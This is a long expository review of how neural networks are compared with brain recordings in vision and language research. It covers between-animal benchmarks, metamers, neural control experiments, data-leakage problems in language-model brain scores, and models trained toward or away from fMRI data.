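No two monkeys have identical brains, so even a perfect model of one monkey would predict another imperfectly. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should pass if it differs from brains no more than brains differ from one another. A model of the whole animal would also have to match the animal's behavior.

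Let $X_i$ be the responses of animal $i$ to a set of images, $X_m$ the model's responses to the same images, and $\mathcal{M}$ a measure of the distance between two sets of responses. The researcher collects two sets of distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{organism}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}$$

The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets and the model's distances are not systematically larger (for example, larger on average).

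The between-animal standard is usually lower than the noise ceiling, which accounts only for unreliable measurement. Suppose that, after correction for noise, one monkey's neurons predict another's with a correlation of 0.70, and a model predicts them with 0.63. The model reaches 63 percent of the noise ceiling but 90 percent of what a second monkey achieves. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90 percent of the between-animal value on common benchmarks for monkey IT, mouse visual cortex and human fMRI. They conclude that these benchmarks leave models little room to improve and that the field needs harder ones. In a frontal area of the monkey brain, however, the best models still predict neurons much less accurately than another monkey's neurons do.

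A model can also pass because the study has too few animals. If the distance is the same in both directions, three monkeys give three distances between brains and three between the model and a brain. A rank test comparing three values with three cannot produce a two-sided p-value below 0.10, so no model can fail it at the usual 0.05 level. The result then depends entirely on the comparison of averages, which is unreliable with so few values.

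The choice of $\mathcal{M}$ also matters, because a model could pass with a flexible map and fail with a strict one. Feather and colleagues leave the choice to the researcher but recommend the strictest map that suits the question. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to find it. They define the inter-animal transform class as the smallest set of functions that maps one animal's responses onto another's as accurately as possible, and propose comparing models with brains using only these functions.

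To judge a candidate set of functions, Thobani and colleagues check whether it matches the same brain area across subjects while keeping different areas apart. They use the score

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same area in different subjects, and $b$ is the average dissimilarity between responses from different areas. With invented values of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, the score is 0.75. A map that is too strict finds little in common even between the same area in two animals. It might give 0.7 and 0.9, for a score of 0.22. One that is too flexible makes everything look alike, perhaps 0.15 and 0.3, for a score of 0.50.

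Thobani and colleagues first tried this on artificial "animals", copies of one network trained from different random starts. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function, which here flattened negative sums toward zero. The sums in two copies were nearly linearly related, but the outputs were less so. Linear regression on the outputs therefore made the copies look more different than they were. The researchers got better predictions by undoing the activation function, fitting a linear map and applying the function again. This method also separated the layers better than linear regression or a stricter method that pairs individual units.

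An approximate version of the same method beat linear regression on recordings from 31 mice. On human fMRI, ridge regression did at least as well, perhaps because each voxel averages over too many neurons for the effect of the activation function to be detectable.

The neural responses of two animals can predict each other, so Thobani and colleagues also map in both directions between model and brain. Suppose a brain area represents shape, and a network represents both shape and the grain of the photograph. A regression from the network to the brain ignores the grain units and scores perfectly. In the other direction, the score falls because the brain's responses cannot predict those units. On human data, the usual mapping from network to brain barely separated the candidate networks, but the reverse mapping clearly favored one whose training encourages nearby units to respond alike, as neighboring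 neurons in the cortex do. Earlier evidence had also favored this network, which best predicted the layout of visual cortex.

Thobani and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction and the ability to identify a mechanism need not conflict. This doesn't necessarily contradict the model-recovery tests, where the fits that best predicted human choices were worst at identifying the right model, because the two findings concern different tasks. Thobani and colleagues' score measures how well a method tells apart brain areas whose locations anatomists already know. Choosing between two networks that both model the same area is harder, and there is no known answer to check the choice against. They also acknowledge that, in the reverse mapping, a unit in the model may look unlike anything in the brain only because the electrodes missed the neurons that match it.

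### Images on which models and people part ways

All these comparisons depend on which images are used. In photographs, fur and faces often occur together, so a model that detects fur could predict a neuron that responds to faces. Researchers can break such correlations by making images that do not occur naturally.

Two images are metamers for an observer if they differ physically but the observer responds to them in the same way. For example, a screen can mix red and green light to look identical to yellow light. To make a metamer for a network, researchers start with noise and adjust the pixels until the network's response matches its response to a chosen photograph. If the network discards the same information as human vision, people should see the two images as alike. When they don't, the network has discarded something that people use. *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and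 Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026) summarizes studies of this kind as finding mismatches with human recognition that prediction benchmarks may miss.

Ono and colleagues tested whether networks fitted to the same brains agree with one another. They took 80 image-recognition networks from 15 architectural families and fitted them to fMRI responses in V1 and human V4 from eight people. They then made 9,000 metamers, which are images designed to leave the predictions of one family unchanged, and measured how much the predictions of the other families changed. They measured change as squared distance, scaled so that 0 means no change and 1 is the average difference between two unrelated photographs. The average change was 0.087 for the family that an image was made for and 0.413 for the others.

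The low value for a metamer's own family is expected, since the researchers optimized the image for that family. The 0.413 is more informative because when one family predicts the same brain response to two images and another predicts a large change, at least one prediction must be wrong. Nobody viewed these metamers in a scanner, so the study cannot show which.

In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Columbia University neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes a way to test which model works like a person. If people and models all read handwritten digits almost perfectly, researchers cannot use ordinary digits for this test. They therefore synthesize an ambiguous image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and ask people what they see. Kriegeskorte calls such images "controversial" stimuli. The method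 also works with animals and with senses other than vision.

Each controversial image is a better test than a photograph on which the models agree, because the result must count against at least one of them. But the method only ranks the candidate models. If people see an 8 and neither model does, both are wrong, and a model that wins every comparison may still lose to one nobody has built yet.

### Driving a neuron to a chosen firing rate

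Prince and colleagues used a related idea to test models on single recording sites in the brain. An encoding model predicts what would make a neuron fire more or less, so researchers should be able to use a good model to design an image that produces a chosen firing rate. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, calls this control an essential criterion for a "digital twin" of a neuron.

In a 2025 pilot, Prince and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. They used one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the right answer despite slight alterations to the image meant to fool it. The researchers recorded from electrodes in face-responsive regions of IT in two macaques. They fitted an encoding model from each network to the responses to 800 photographs, and the two models predicted responses to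 new photographs about equally well.

They then chose the five most reliable recording sites in each monkey and ten starting photographs. For each site, they used each encoding model to alter each photograph in 11 steps, with predicted responses ranging from suppressed to enhanced. The monkeys saw the images the next day. The table gives the average correlation between the intended and measured responses.

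| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.470 | 0.855 |
| Second monkey | 0.308 | 0.711 |

The adversarially trained network mostly changed the outlines of faces, while the ordinary one changed textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made controversial images, for which one model predicted strong firing and the other predicted suppression. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. The pilot showed that two networks can predict neural responses equally well but differ greatly in how well they can be used to control them. Because it tested only two networks and ten sites, it is weaker evidence that adversarial training in general makes networks more like the brain.

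In October, Prince, Wang and colleagues reported a larger experiment in the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026). They tested leading models that had appeared to predict neurons equally well. Each model again had to synthesize series of images that would drive a neuron to 11 firing rates, some within its normal range and others far beyond it. Monkeys viewed the images while the team recorded the neurons' responses. The extreme rates are a hard test because no photograph in the training data produced them, so the model has to be right about what the neuron responds to. The models differed in how precisely they could control the neurons.

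*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) had described the pattern in May. Models varied dramatically in how well they could control neurons, and strong prediction did not guarantee control. The models that failed tended to add fine detail to their images that had little effect on the neurons. Yet some of these models could predict which images made by other models would control the neurons.

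Wang and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear model. Let $x$ be the features of an image and $w$ the fitted weights, so that the predicted response is $w^\top x$. Prediction only requires $w^\top x$ to be right for natural images. Controlling the neuron means changing the image in the direction of $w$, so errors in $w$ that hardly affected prediction can dominate the change.

A model can fail to control a neuron and still correctly predict its response to another model's images. For example, an invented neuron responds only to shape, with true weights of 1 for shape and 0 for fine detail. In natural photographs, shape has a standard deviation of 10 and fine detail has a standard deviation of 0.1. If a regression correctly gives shape a weight of 1 but wrongly gives fine detail a weight of 3, and the two features are uncorrelated, the predicted and true responses to photographs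 still correlate at more than 0.999, because fine detail barely varies. Moving an image along the model's weights to raise the firing rate adds 1 unit of shape and 3 of fine detail. The model predicts an increase of $1 \times 1 + 3 \times 3 = 10$, but the neuron's response rises by 1. If a better model's image adds only shape, the faulty model predicts the response correctly.

The theory implies that part of the failure may come from the fitting rather than the network. A noisy neuron or too few images can make the estimated weights for fine detail inaccurate, even if the network contains the right features. A poor control score is therefore evidence against the combination of the network and its fitted weights. To find out which is responsible for the poor score, researchers could fit the same network in several ways and repeat the test. Prince and colleagues have proposed such comparisons.

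### The dispute over prediction and explanation

According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that networks trained on vast amounts of brain data will keep improving, as language models did with text. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink are among those that released or began building such "foundation models" of human or mouse brains in 2026. In a paired article in *The Journal of Neuroscience* that November, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault, lead author of the roadmap on neuroscience and AI safety, debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether such an explanation requires a model of the body.

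One reason for doubt is that a model can be too complicated for anyone to learn from. *Why neural foundation models work*, an essay in The Transmitter, contrasts these models with Newton's laws, which we can use to explain to a child why pulling in his arms makes him spin faster on a chair. Foundation models may have no such short description and remain "incredible prediction machines". *Trading places*, also in The Transmitter, raises an objection that would apply even to a simple model. A causal explanation has to identify which relations persist when someone intervenes on a system's parts, and a benchmark such as Brain-Score involves no such interventions.

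Accurate predictions may still be valuable even if nobody understands them. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* raises the possibility that they could lead to drugs that cross the blood-brain barrier. Some control of neurons is already possible. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, altered what monkeys saw to change the activity of chosen groups of IT neurons, without surgery to stimulate them. This shows that prediction is useful, but it doesn't resolve the skeptics' doubts about explanation.

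A better reply is that researchers can study a predictive model in ways they cannot study a brain, and use what they learn to work toward an explanation. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes a project that compressed large models of V4 neurons into much smaller ones that were simple enough to examine. The small models shared similar filters in their early stages and then combined them in different ways. By examining a model neuron that detected dots, the researchers arrived at a hypothesis about the circuit behind dot-selective neurons in the real V4.

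The argument about the body is partly about feedback. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* points out that most of the input to the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and V1, comes from sources other than the eye, and that a significant part of it is feedback from V1. Standard networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-50 pass information in only one direction. They predict visual neurons well without this known feedback connection, which is a strong reason not to infer a mechanism from a brain score. The essay also describes a recently dead trout that surges upstream because of how its body interacts with the current. A network could learn to control swimming and still be wrong about how a fish does it. The body matters less for a monkey that sits still and looks at photographs than for an animal that moves about, but natural vision also involves movement.

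The visual evidence firmly supports the predictive claim, at least for natural photographs, and partly supports the representational claim. A linear map from a network can predict much of the variation in visual cortex responses across photographs. But different networks give different predictions about which changes to an image leave those responses unchanged, so they cannot all carry the same information as the brain.

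Prince and colleagues present control as a test of mechanistic alignment, and it can rule out a model that responds to the wrong features. Passing the test is weaker evidence for a mechanism, because the experimenters change only the image and don't intervene on the brain. Two circuits that respond identically to every image would do equally well, even if only one used feedback. Distinguishing them would require intervening on the circuit, for instance by silencing the feedback to see whether the neuron's response changes. The dot-detector hypothesis is specific enough to test this way. These experiments don't address the goal claim, since none of them tested what a monkey or a network was trying to achieve.

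## The language areas: what a language model's brain score measures

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings from the language network, a group of areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes that respond to spoken and written language. They fitted encoding models to three datasets. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, predicted the brain recordings best, and in one dataset it explained all the variance up to the noise ceiling. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to have higher brain scores, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. Even transformers with random weights did surprisingly well, which suggested that the architecture alone makes a network's computation more like the brain's.

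Other researchers built on all three findings. The findings turned out to depend heavily on how the data had been divided for testing.

### Neighboring sentences on both sides of the test

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalyzed the same three datasets. They focused on one in which people lay in a scanner and read short passages, most of them four sentences long, one sentence at a time. This dataset came from two experiments, one with 96 passages and nine readers and the other with 72 passages and six readers.

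Schrimpf and colleagues had shuffled the sentences before splitting them into training and test data. The second sentence of a passage could therefore be in the test set while the first and third were in the training set. Brain responses to neighboring sentences resemble each other, partly because a passage keeps to its topic and partly because brain signals change slowly whatever the person is reading. Another way of writing the ridge regression prediction makes the leak visible:

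$$\hat{y}_{\text{test}} = K_{\text{test,train}}\,(K_{\text{train}} + \alpha I)^{-1}\,y_{\text{train}}$$

Each entry of $K$ is the dot product of two sentences' features, which measures how similar the features are. The prediction for a test sentence is thus a weighted sum of the responses to the training sentences. Suppose a passage has three sentences, each with a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbors and 0 with any other sentence. If there is no penalty and the first and third sentences evoked responses of 1.2 and 0.8 above average, the prediction for the second is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0. This may well be close to the true response, even though the features contain no information about the words.

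Feghhi and colleagues built a model that works this way. They gave every sentence its own feature, set to 1 for that sentence and 0 for all others, and then blurred the values across neighboring sentences within a passage. As a result, neighboring sentences share features, but sentences from different passages don't. On shuffled data, this model beat GPT-2 XL in both experiments and accounted for 81.5 percent of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 62.7 percent in the other. If researchers hold out whole passages instead, the model must score zero, because no training sentence shares features with any test sentence.

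GPT-2 XL still scored above zero on whole held-out passages, but different layers scored best. With shuffled data, the early and late layers did best and the middle layers did worst, whereas the middle layers did best with held-out passages. Across layers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.929 in the first experiment and −0.764 in the second, so using the shuffled scores to rank layers by how brain-like they are would have given nearly the reverse order. A layer can score well on shuffled data by giving neighboring sentences similar vectors and keeping passages apart, but scoring well on new passages requires information that carries over from one text to another. The layers that were better at the first were apparently worse at the second.

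Two years later, the same group expanded its analysis in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). They turned each sentence's tokens into one vector by taking the last token, the average or the sum. The layer scores still reversed on the passages, with correlations of −0.60, −0.86 and −0.85. The scores also reversed for two of the three methods in fMRI data from people listening to stories. They did not reverse in recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain, where the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.61.

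Two of the 2021 conclusions about trained models failed under the stricter test. Among models that use context, better next-word prediction was no longer associated with higher brain scores. Transformers that read from left to right, as GPT-2 does, had no consistent advantage over transformers that read in both directions or over recurrent networks. Some of their earlier advantage had come from using only the last token, which was always a period. On the passages, left-to-right transformers scored significantly higher in 51.1 percent of comparisons when only the last token was used, but in fewer than 10 percent when the average or sum across tokens was used.

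This correction applies only to work on three datasets. Of 28 studies that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed on other data, only one had shuffled its data. Studies with longer and more natural stories often find that models that are better at predicting the next word have higher brain scores.

### What simple features can explain

GPT-2 XL predicts new passages better than chance, so something in its activations must match something in the recordings. Hadidi and colleagues tried to account for it with the position of a sentence or word in the text, the number of words, and GloVe, an older set of word vectors. GloVe gives "bat" the same vector in a cave and on a baseball field. They measured the overlap as

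$$\Omega = \left(1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{simple+LLM}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{LLM}}}\right) \times 100\%$$

where each $R^2$ is the share of variance that a set of features explains in held-out data. Suppose the simple features explain 8 percent, the language model 7 percent and both together 9 percent. The language model adds 1 point to the simple features, so they account for 1 − 1/7, or 86 percent, of what it explains.

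For the passages, simple features accounted for over 85 percent of what GPT-2 XL explained in the brain data, and adding GPT-2 XL to them significantly improved the prediction in about 3.4 percent of voxels. For the electrode recordings, position alone accounted for over 80 percent. For the stories, position and word rate accounted for nearly 100 percent, though GPT-2 XL explained so little there that the ratio is unstable.

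Those percentages don't mean that everything GPT-2 XL predicts is trivial. GloVe's vectors carry a good deal of word meaning. Position may also be a proxy for something linguistic, since activity at many sites in the electrode data rises through a sentence as the reader builds up its meaning. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the brain tracks position itself or content that changes with position. Small datasets may also put a model with 1,600 features per token at a disadvantage against a handful of simple features. Still, the overlap means that we can't use these three datasets to attribute GPT-2 XL's score to its handling of context or grammar.

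The untrained model is a clearer case. Feghhi and colleagues worked out how a random GPT-2 XL gets information about a passage. A function in its first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly above zero, so every token adds a small positive amount, and the sum over a sentence grows with its length. The network also adds a fixed random vector for each position in the text, which makes its representations of sentences at the same place in different passages somewhat similar. Length and position explained everything that the random network explained, and adding the network to them did not significantly improve the prediction in any voxel. Hadidi and colleagues put the overlap above 98 percent across the three datasets. The high scores of untrained models are therefore not evidence that transformers are built like the brain.

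Other hidden correlations are harder to foresee. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models that had only received text but predicted activity in the auditory cortex, where the brain processes sound. Longer written words usually have more speech sounds. The models represented the number of letters, the auditory cortex responded to the sounds, and the encoding model relied on the correlation between them. When Toneva's group located and disrupted the models' information about word length, the models no longer predicted the activity. The group had suspected a shortcut because neuroscientists already know roughly what the auditory cortex does. In an area whose function is unknown, researchers might have mistaken the same score for a discovery.

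### The small part of a model that predicts the brain

In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) asked how much of a model's activations an encoding model needs. They used electrode recordings from nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast and three who watched the film *Cars 2*, and fMRI data from eight people who listened to stories.

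They first fitted a ridge regression from the activations $X$ to all the recording sites at once, which gave weights $W$ and predictions $\hat{Y} = XW$. They then found the $k$ patterns across recording sites, $V_k$, that captured most of the variation in $\hat{Y}$. The matrix $A_k = WV_k$ gives the directions in the model's activations that produce those patterns. Finally, they kept only these $k$ directions of the activations, fitted a new encoding model to them and tested it on held-out data.

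Between 1 and 3 percent of the dimensions were enough to match the full score. In GPT-2 XL, that would be 16 to 48 of 1,600. For the podcast, the average was 20 dimensions. The usual way to compress data, keeping the directions along which the activations vary most, generally took hundreds. Most of what varies in a language model therefore isn't needed to match its full brain score. Directions learned from other people also worked for a new person with only tens of dimensions, so the selected directions are not specific to one brain.

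The small number may reflect the recordings more than the models. A linear map needs at most one direction in the model for each independent pattern it predicts. If noisy or coarse recordings contain only 20 predictable patterns, 20 directions are enough, however rich the model is. Paris and Finn leave open whether that is the cause or whether the models lack some of what the brain represents. The result held across their models, including a GPT-2 with random weights, so a small set of predictive directions is not evidence that a network has learned language.

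Sentence position and GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word were easier to read from the selected directions than from an equal number of high-variance directions in all three datasets. The loudness of the recording was also easier to read in some cases, although the models had received only a transcript. As with word length, the directions probably carry text features that correlate with sound. The pattern of which features were easier to read was similar in the two electrode datasets (a correlation of 0.70), but neither pattern resembled the one from fMRI (−0.11 and −0.12). Which part of a language model looks brain-like therefore depends partly on the recording device.

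Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, still found correlations between models and fMRI after reducing the number of dimensions and with new measures of similarity, so the match is not an artifact of having thousands of features to fit.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied a far stricter standard that required each comparison to pass four tests. The model's features had to predict held-out responses better than a range of controls, such as random features or the model's own features shifted in time. The pattern of matches between model and brain had to resemble the pattern between two brains. Removing a candidate mechanism from the features had to worsen prediction of the matching brain signals in particular. Finally, the model's agreement with the brain had to be reasonably close to the agreement between brain recordings.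 None of the 146 combined comparisons passed all four tests. The tests can be passed, since an artificial signal that Jia planted in simulated data passed them all.

This negative result is hard to interpret. In the first test, only 35 of 414 comparisons correlated positively with the brain, even before Jia applied any controls. Paris and Finn obtained usable predictions from two of the same three sources of recordings, so Jia's encoding models may have been weak. Jia never ran the prediction and removal tests on real brain data, and nobody knows whether a second human brain would have passed all four tests. The more useful finding comes from comparing the controls. 196 of the 414 comparisons beat a simple baseline, so a researcher who used only that baseline would have reported plenty of alignment, but none of the 196 also beat the best of the harder controls.

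### Who did what to whom

Grammar is difficult to separate from vocabulary in ordinary stories, because sentences with different meanings nearly always use different words. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, wrote 108 sentences to separate them. In one, "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director", swapping "cameraman" and "director" changes who brought the equipment to whom but keeps all the same words.

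Thirty people read the sentences in a high-resolution scanner. Fodor and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to check whether models and brains treated the same pairs of sentences as alike. Every model correlated positively with the language network across all 5,778 pairs, as expected when most pairs differ in their words. The informative test used 918 pairs that shared most of their words.

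| Model | Correlation with the language network |
|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Five transformers, averaged | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 |
| Separate vector for each role (who acts, who receives) | 0.070 |

The average of the word vectors did worst because it is nearly the same for a sentence and its swapped version, while the brain's responses to the two differ. Transformers did better, but significantly worse than the model with a vector for each role. So on these sentences, brains and language models group meanings differently, which counts against the claim that they carry the same information.

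It is unclear how much weight this result deserves. The best correlation, 0.070, corresponds to about half a percent of the variance. Fodor and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning, and those ratings correlated with the brain data at almost exactly zero, so a model that doesn't match the scans may still get the meaning right. RSA also compares whole vectors, so it could miss information about who did what if a transformer stores it in a few directions that hardly affect the overall similarity between two sentences. An encoding model could still find that information.

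### Similarity from shared statistics

Brain scores also change during training. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, in *From Language to Cognition*, followed models of eight sizes through 34 stages of training, up to 300 billion tokens. Alignment with the brain rose along with formal competence, which is knowledge of the rules of a language, but was less closely related to functional competence, the ability to use language to get things done. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review that discusses these results, alignment peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, within the first 3 percent of training, and then levelled off or fell. The review also notes that larger models produce estimates of word surprise that fit human reading times less well.

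The language network plausibly handles mostly language itself, while other areas handle reasoning and world knowledge. If so, a model would soon learn what that network represents and then learn things the network does not represent. A brain score from these areas would therefore be weak evidence of what a model can reason about, and even weaker evidence of what it is trying to do.

The early rise could occur without a common mechanism, because two systems can come to resemble each other by learning from similar material. "Doctor" and "nurse" appear in similar sentences, so any system that learns from the contexts in which words appear will represent the two as related. This applies to GloVe, which counts neighboring words, to a transformer, and to a person who grows up among English speakers.

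The Platonic representation hypothesis extends this idea beyond language. It holds that as models grow and improve, they converge on a single representation of the world. If brains represent that world too, improving models should come to resemble them. *Brain–Language Model Alignment* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 fMRI studies with this hypothesis in mind. If the hypothesis is right, good models will resemble brains whatever algorithm they run, and the resemblance is evidence about the world they both represent. The plateau that AlKhamissi and colleagues found does not fit a simple version of the hypothesis in which better models always match the brain better. But the language network is only one part of the brain, and models might still be converging with other parts.

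*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) tests the role of training material by comparing models trained on simple English stories with models trained on computer code. Their brain scores did not differ significantly in the first block of layers, but the English-trained models predicted the brain better in every later block, by up to 0.079 in correlation. English therefore contributes something that code does not, even though code is also structured. However, convergence among models is not enough by itself. Models trained on binary data agreed with one another almost as closely as the English-trained models did, but their activations occupied only about three effective dimensions, compared with about 26 for the English-trained models.

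### Shared principles or an undetermined mechanism

Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, argue that the resemblance extends to how language is represented and learned. In their view, the brain and a language model both represent sounds, grammar and meaning together as patterns over many units, without a separate store of symbols and rules for each, and both learn these patterns by predicting words from their context.

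Some of their evidence comes from about 100 hours of natural conversation recorded with electrodes inside the brain. Activations from Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, predicted the recordings far better than the categories linguists use, such as speech sounds and parts of speech. Whisper's audio layers predicted activity best in areas for hearing and speaking, and its text layers did so in higher language areas. Many recording sites responded to a mixture of both. In another study, a model's vector for a word began to predict brain activity before the listener heard the word. The effect persisted when the researchers removed the influence of the preceding words, but neuroscientists still argue about what it means.

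Nastase and colleagues concede that a successful encoding model doesn't show that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm. One large difference they list is that a transformer has exact access to thousands of earlier tokens, while a listener has to condense each sentence before the next one arrives. Another is that a person would need thousands of years to read the text that trained the newer GPT models. They argue that the two systems share a format, in which both spread information over many units to solve the same learning problem.

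Murphy (September 2026) objects that alignment leaves the mechanism undetermined. The model comparisons by Hadidi and colleagues show how serious this problem is. A left-to-right transformer has access to all the earlier words, a recurrent network keeps a running summary of them, and a two-way transformer also uses later words, which someone listening to speech cannot do. On the stricter test, none of the three had a consistent advantage.

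The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about what to conclude from it. Both accept that prediction alone cannot identify an algorithm, but Nastase and colleagues conclude that language models succeed because of principles that also govern brains. The shared format is weak evidence for that claim, because nearly every neural network spreads information over many units, including one trained on code and one with random weights. The Whisper results are stronger evidence because they compare rival descriptions, and the linguists' categories do worse. They show that the brain's activity is richer than a list of speech sounds and word classes, but many mechanisms could explain that. The findings of Fodor and colleagues support the other side, since the models with explicit roles matched the brain best, although a brain could keep roles apart without using symbols.

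A model can predict brain activity without working like a brain. An untrained GPT-2 XL, for example, has learned no language but still predicts recordings from the language network. Much of the enthusiasm for brain scores nevertheless rests on inferring that a model works like a brain because it predicts one. This inference is invalid because, even if any model that worked like a brain would predict it, other models might too. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* gives the example of concluding that the brain predicts upcoming words because a model trained to predict them fits the brain well.

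An invalid argument can still provide some evidence, but Bayes' rule shows that this one provides little. Suppose the probability that a model processes sentences as people do is 0.2. If it does, it has a 95 percent chance of predicting the brain. If it doesn't, it still has a 90 percent chance because of shared statistics and hidden correlations. Success would raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.21, while failure would lower it to 0.11. Failure is more informative, although it may also come from noisy data or a poorly fitted map. A low brain score is also compatible with good next-word prediction. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* describes models that were deliberately misaligned with the brain and still predicted the next word well.

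A better test is one that a model with the wrong mechanism would probably fail. Testing models on sentences that keep the same words but change who does what to whom is a step in that direction, and so is trying to control brain responses with chosen sentences. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an experiment in which researchers used a GPT-based encoding model to choose sentences that should raise or lower the language network's response. The sentences had the intended effects in people whose brain data had not been used to fit the model. But the response depended mainly on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was, and many different mechanisms could be sensitive to both.

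## Language models trained toward and away from brain recordings

A brain score does not show whether a model needs the information that predicts the recording. Models that are better at language often have higher brain scores, but both could result from more training text. A stronger test is to train a model toward a higher or lower brain score, keep the rest of its training as similar as possible, and see what else changes. If nothing else does, the model probably does not need that information. (A high brain score is also called brain alignment, which is unrelated to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.)

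### Removing what predicts the brain

Gabriele Merlin and Mariya Toneva trained language models toward and away from brain recordings in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, a 2026 ICLR paper. They started with three small language models: BERT, GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama. Their fMRI data came from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter*, one word every half second, and six who read 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. They made three versions of each model for each person.

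The brain-misaligned version has two outputs. One predicts words as usual, and the other, the brain head, is a linear map that predicts the person's responses to the same text. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{lm} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{ba}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{lm}$ is the error in predicting words. $\mathcal{L}_{ba}$ is minus the squared correlation between predicted and measured responses, averaged over voxels in language areas. Training adjusts the brain head to lower $\mathcal{L}_{ba}$, but a step called gradient reversal flips the sign of that signal before it reaches the rest of the model. In simplified form, with $\eta$ as the step size, the model's own weights $\theta$ change by

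$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(0.1\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{lm}}{\partial \theta} - 10\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{ba}}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

The head therefore gets better at finding information about the brain, while the model loses the information the head finds. Squaring the correlation makes training push it toward zero, which is necessary because a correlation of −0.4 is as informative as one of 0.4.

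The brain-preserving version went through the same training, including the reversal, but with the brain images shuffled so that they no longer matched the text. This left little real brain information to remove. For the brain-tuned version, Merlin and Toneva used the correct images without the reversal, which raises the correlation.

They then compared how well the misaligned and preserving versions predicted words in held-out parts of the same text. They kept a pair only if the two versions did not differ significantly on this task and the misaligned version predicted the brain significantly worse. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, six of the eight people met both conditions. The check for equal ability is fairly weak, because a small real difference can fail to reach significance, and a misaligned model might be worse on other kinds of text.

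Merlin and Toneva tested the models on more than 200 datasets from the Holmes benchmark. For each dataset, they trained probes from six random starts to predict a linguistic property from a model's activations, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject or whom a pronoun refers to. They counted a dataset as a win for a model if that model's probes did significantly better than the other's. The table shows the overall comparisons.

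| Model and text | Preserving beat misaligned | Tuned beat preserving | Tuned beat the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | no significant gain |
| BERT, *Moth* | p < 0.01 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.05 |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | p = 0.055 | p < 0.001 | no significant gain |
| GPT-2, *Moth* | inconsistent | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
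| Llama, *Moth* | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p < 0.01 |

Across the six combinations, the preserving models won significantly more often than the misaligned ones. The damage was clearest in grammar and meaning, but no single area of language showed a significant difference when Merlin and Toneva averaged over all combinations. Win rates are also a poor measure of effect size. A model that is half a point better on every dataset can win them all if its probes vary little, so the misaligned models may be only slightly worse.

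The shuffled control rules out explanations such as the extra training, the choice of text and the reversal procedure itself. But the misaligned models may have done worse simply because they changed more, since their training had real information to remove. A more serious problem is that recordings of someone reading also reflect word length, word frequency and grammar, as the work on confounds in brain scores found. A model that loses this information will do worse on language tasks whether or not it represents language as a brain does. To isolate the brain's contribution, researchers could remove a similar amount of linguistic information using another language model's activations as the target, and check whether performance on language tasks falls less.

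Merlin and Toneva's results support the conclusion that information that predicts brain recordings overlaps with information needed for language tasks. This is narrower than their own conclusion that brain alignment is crucial for linguistic competence.

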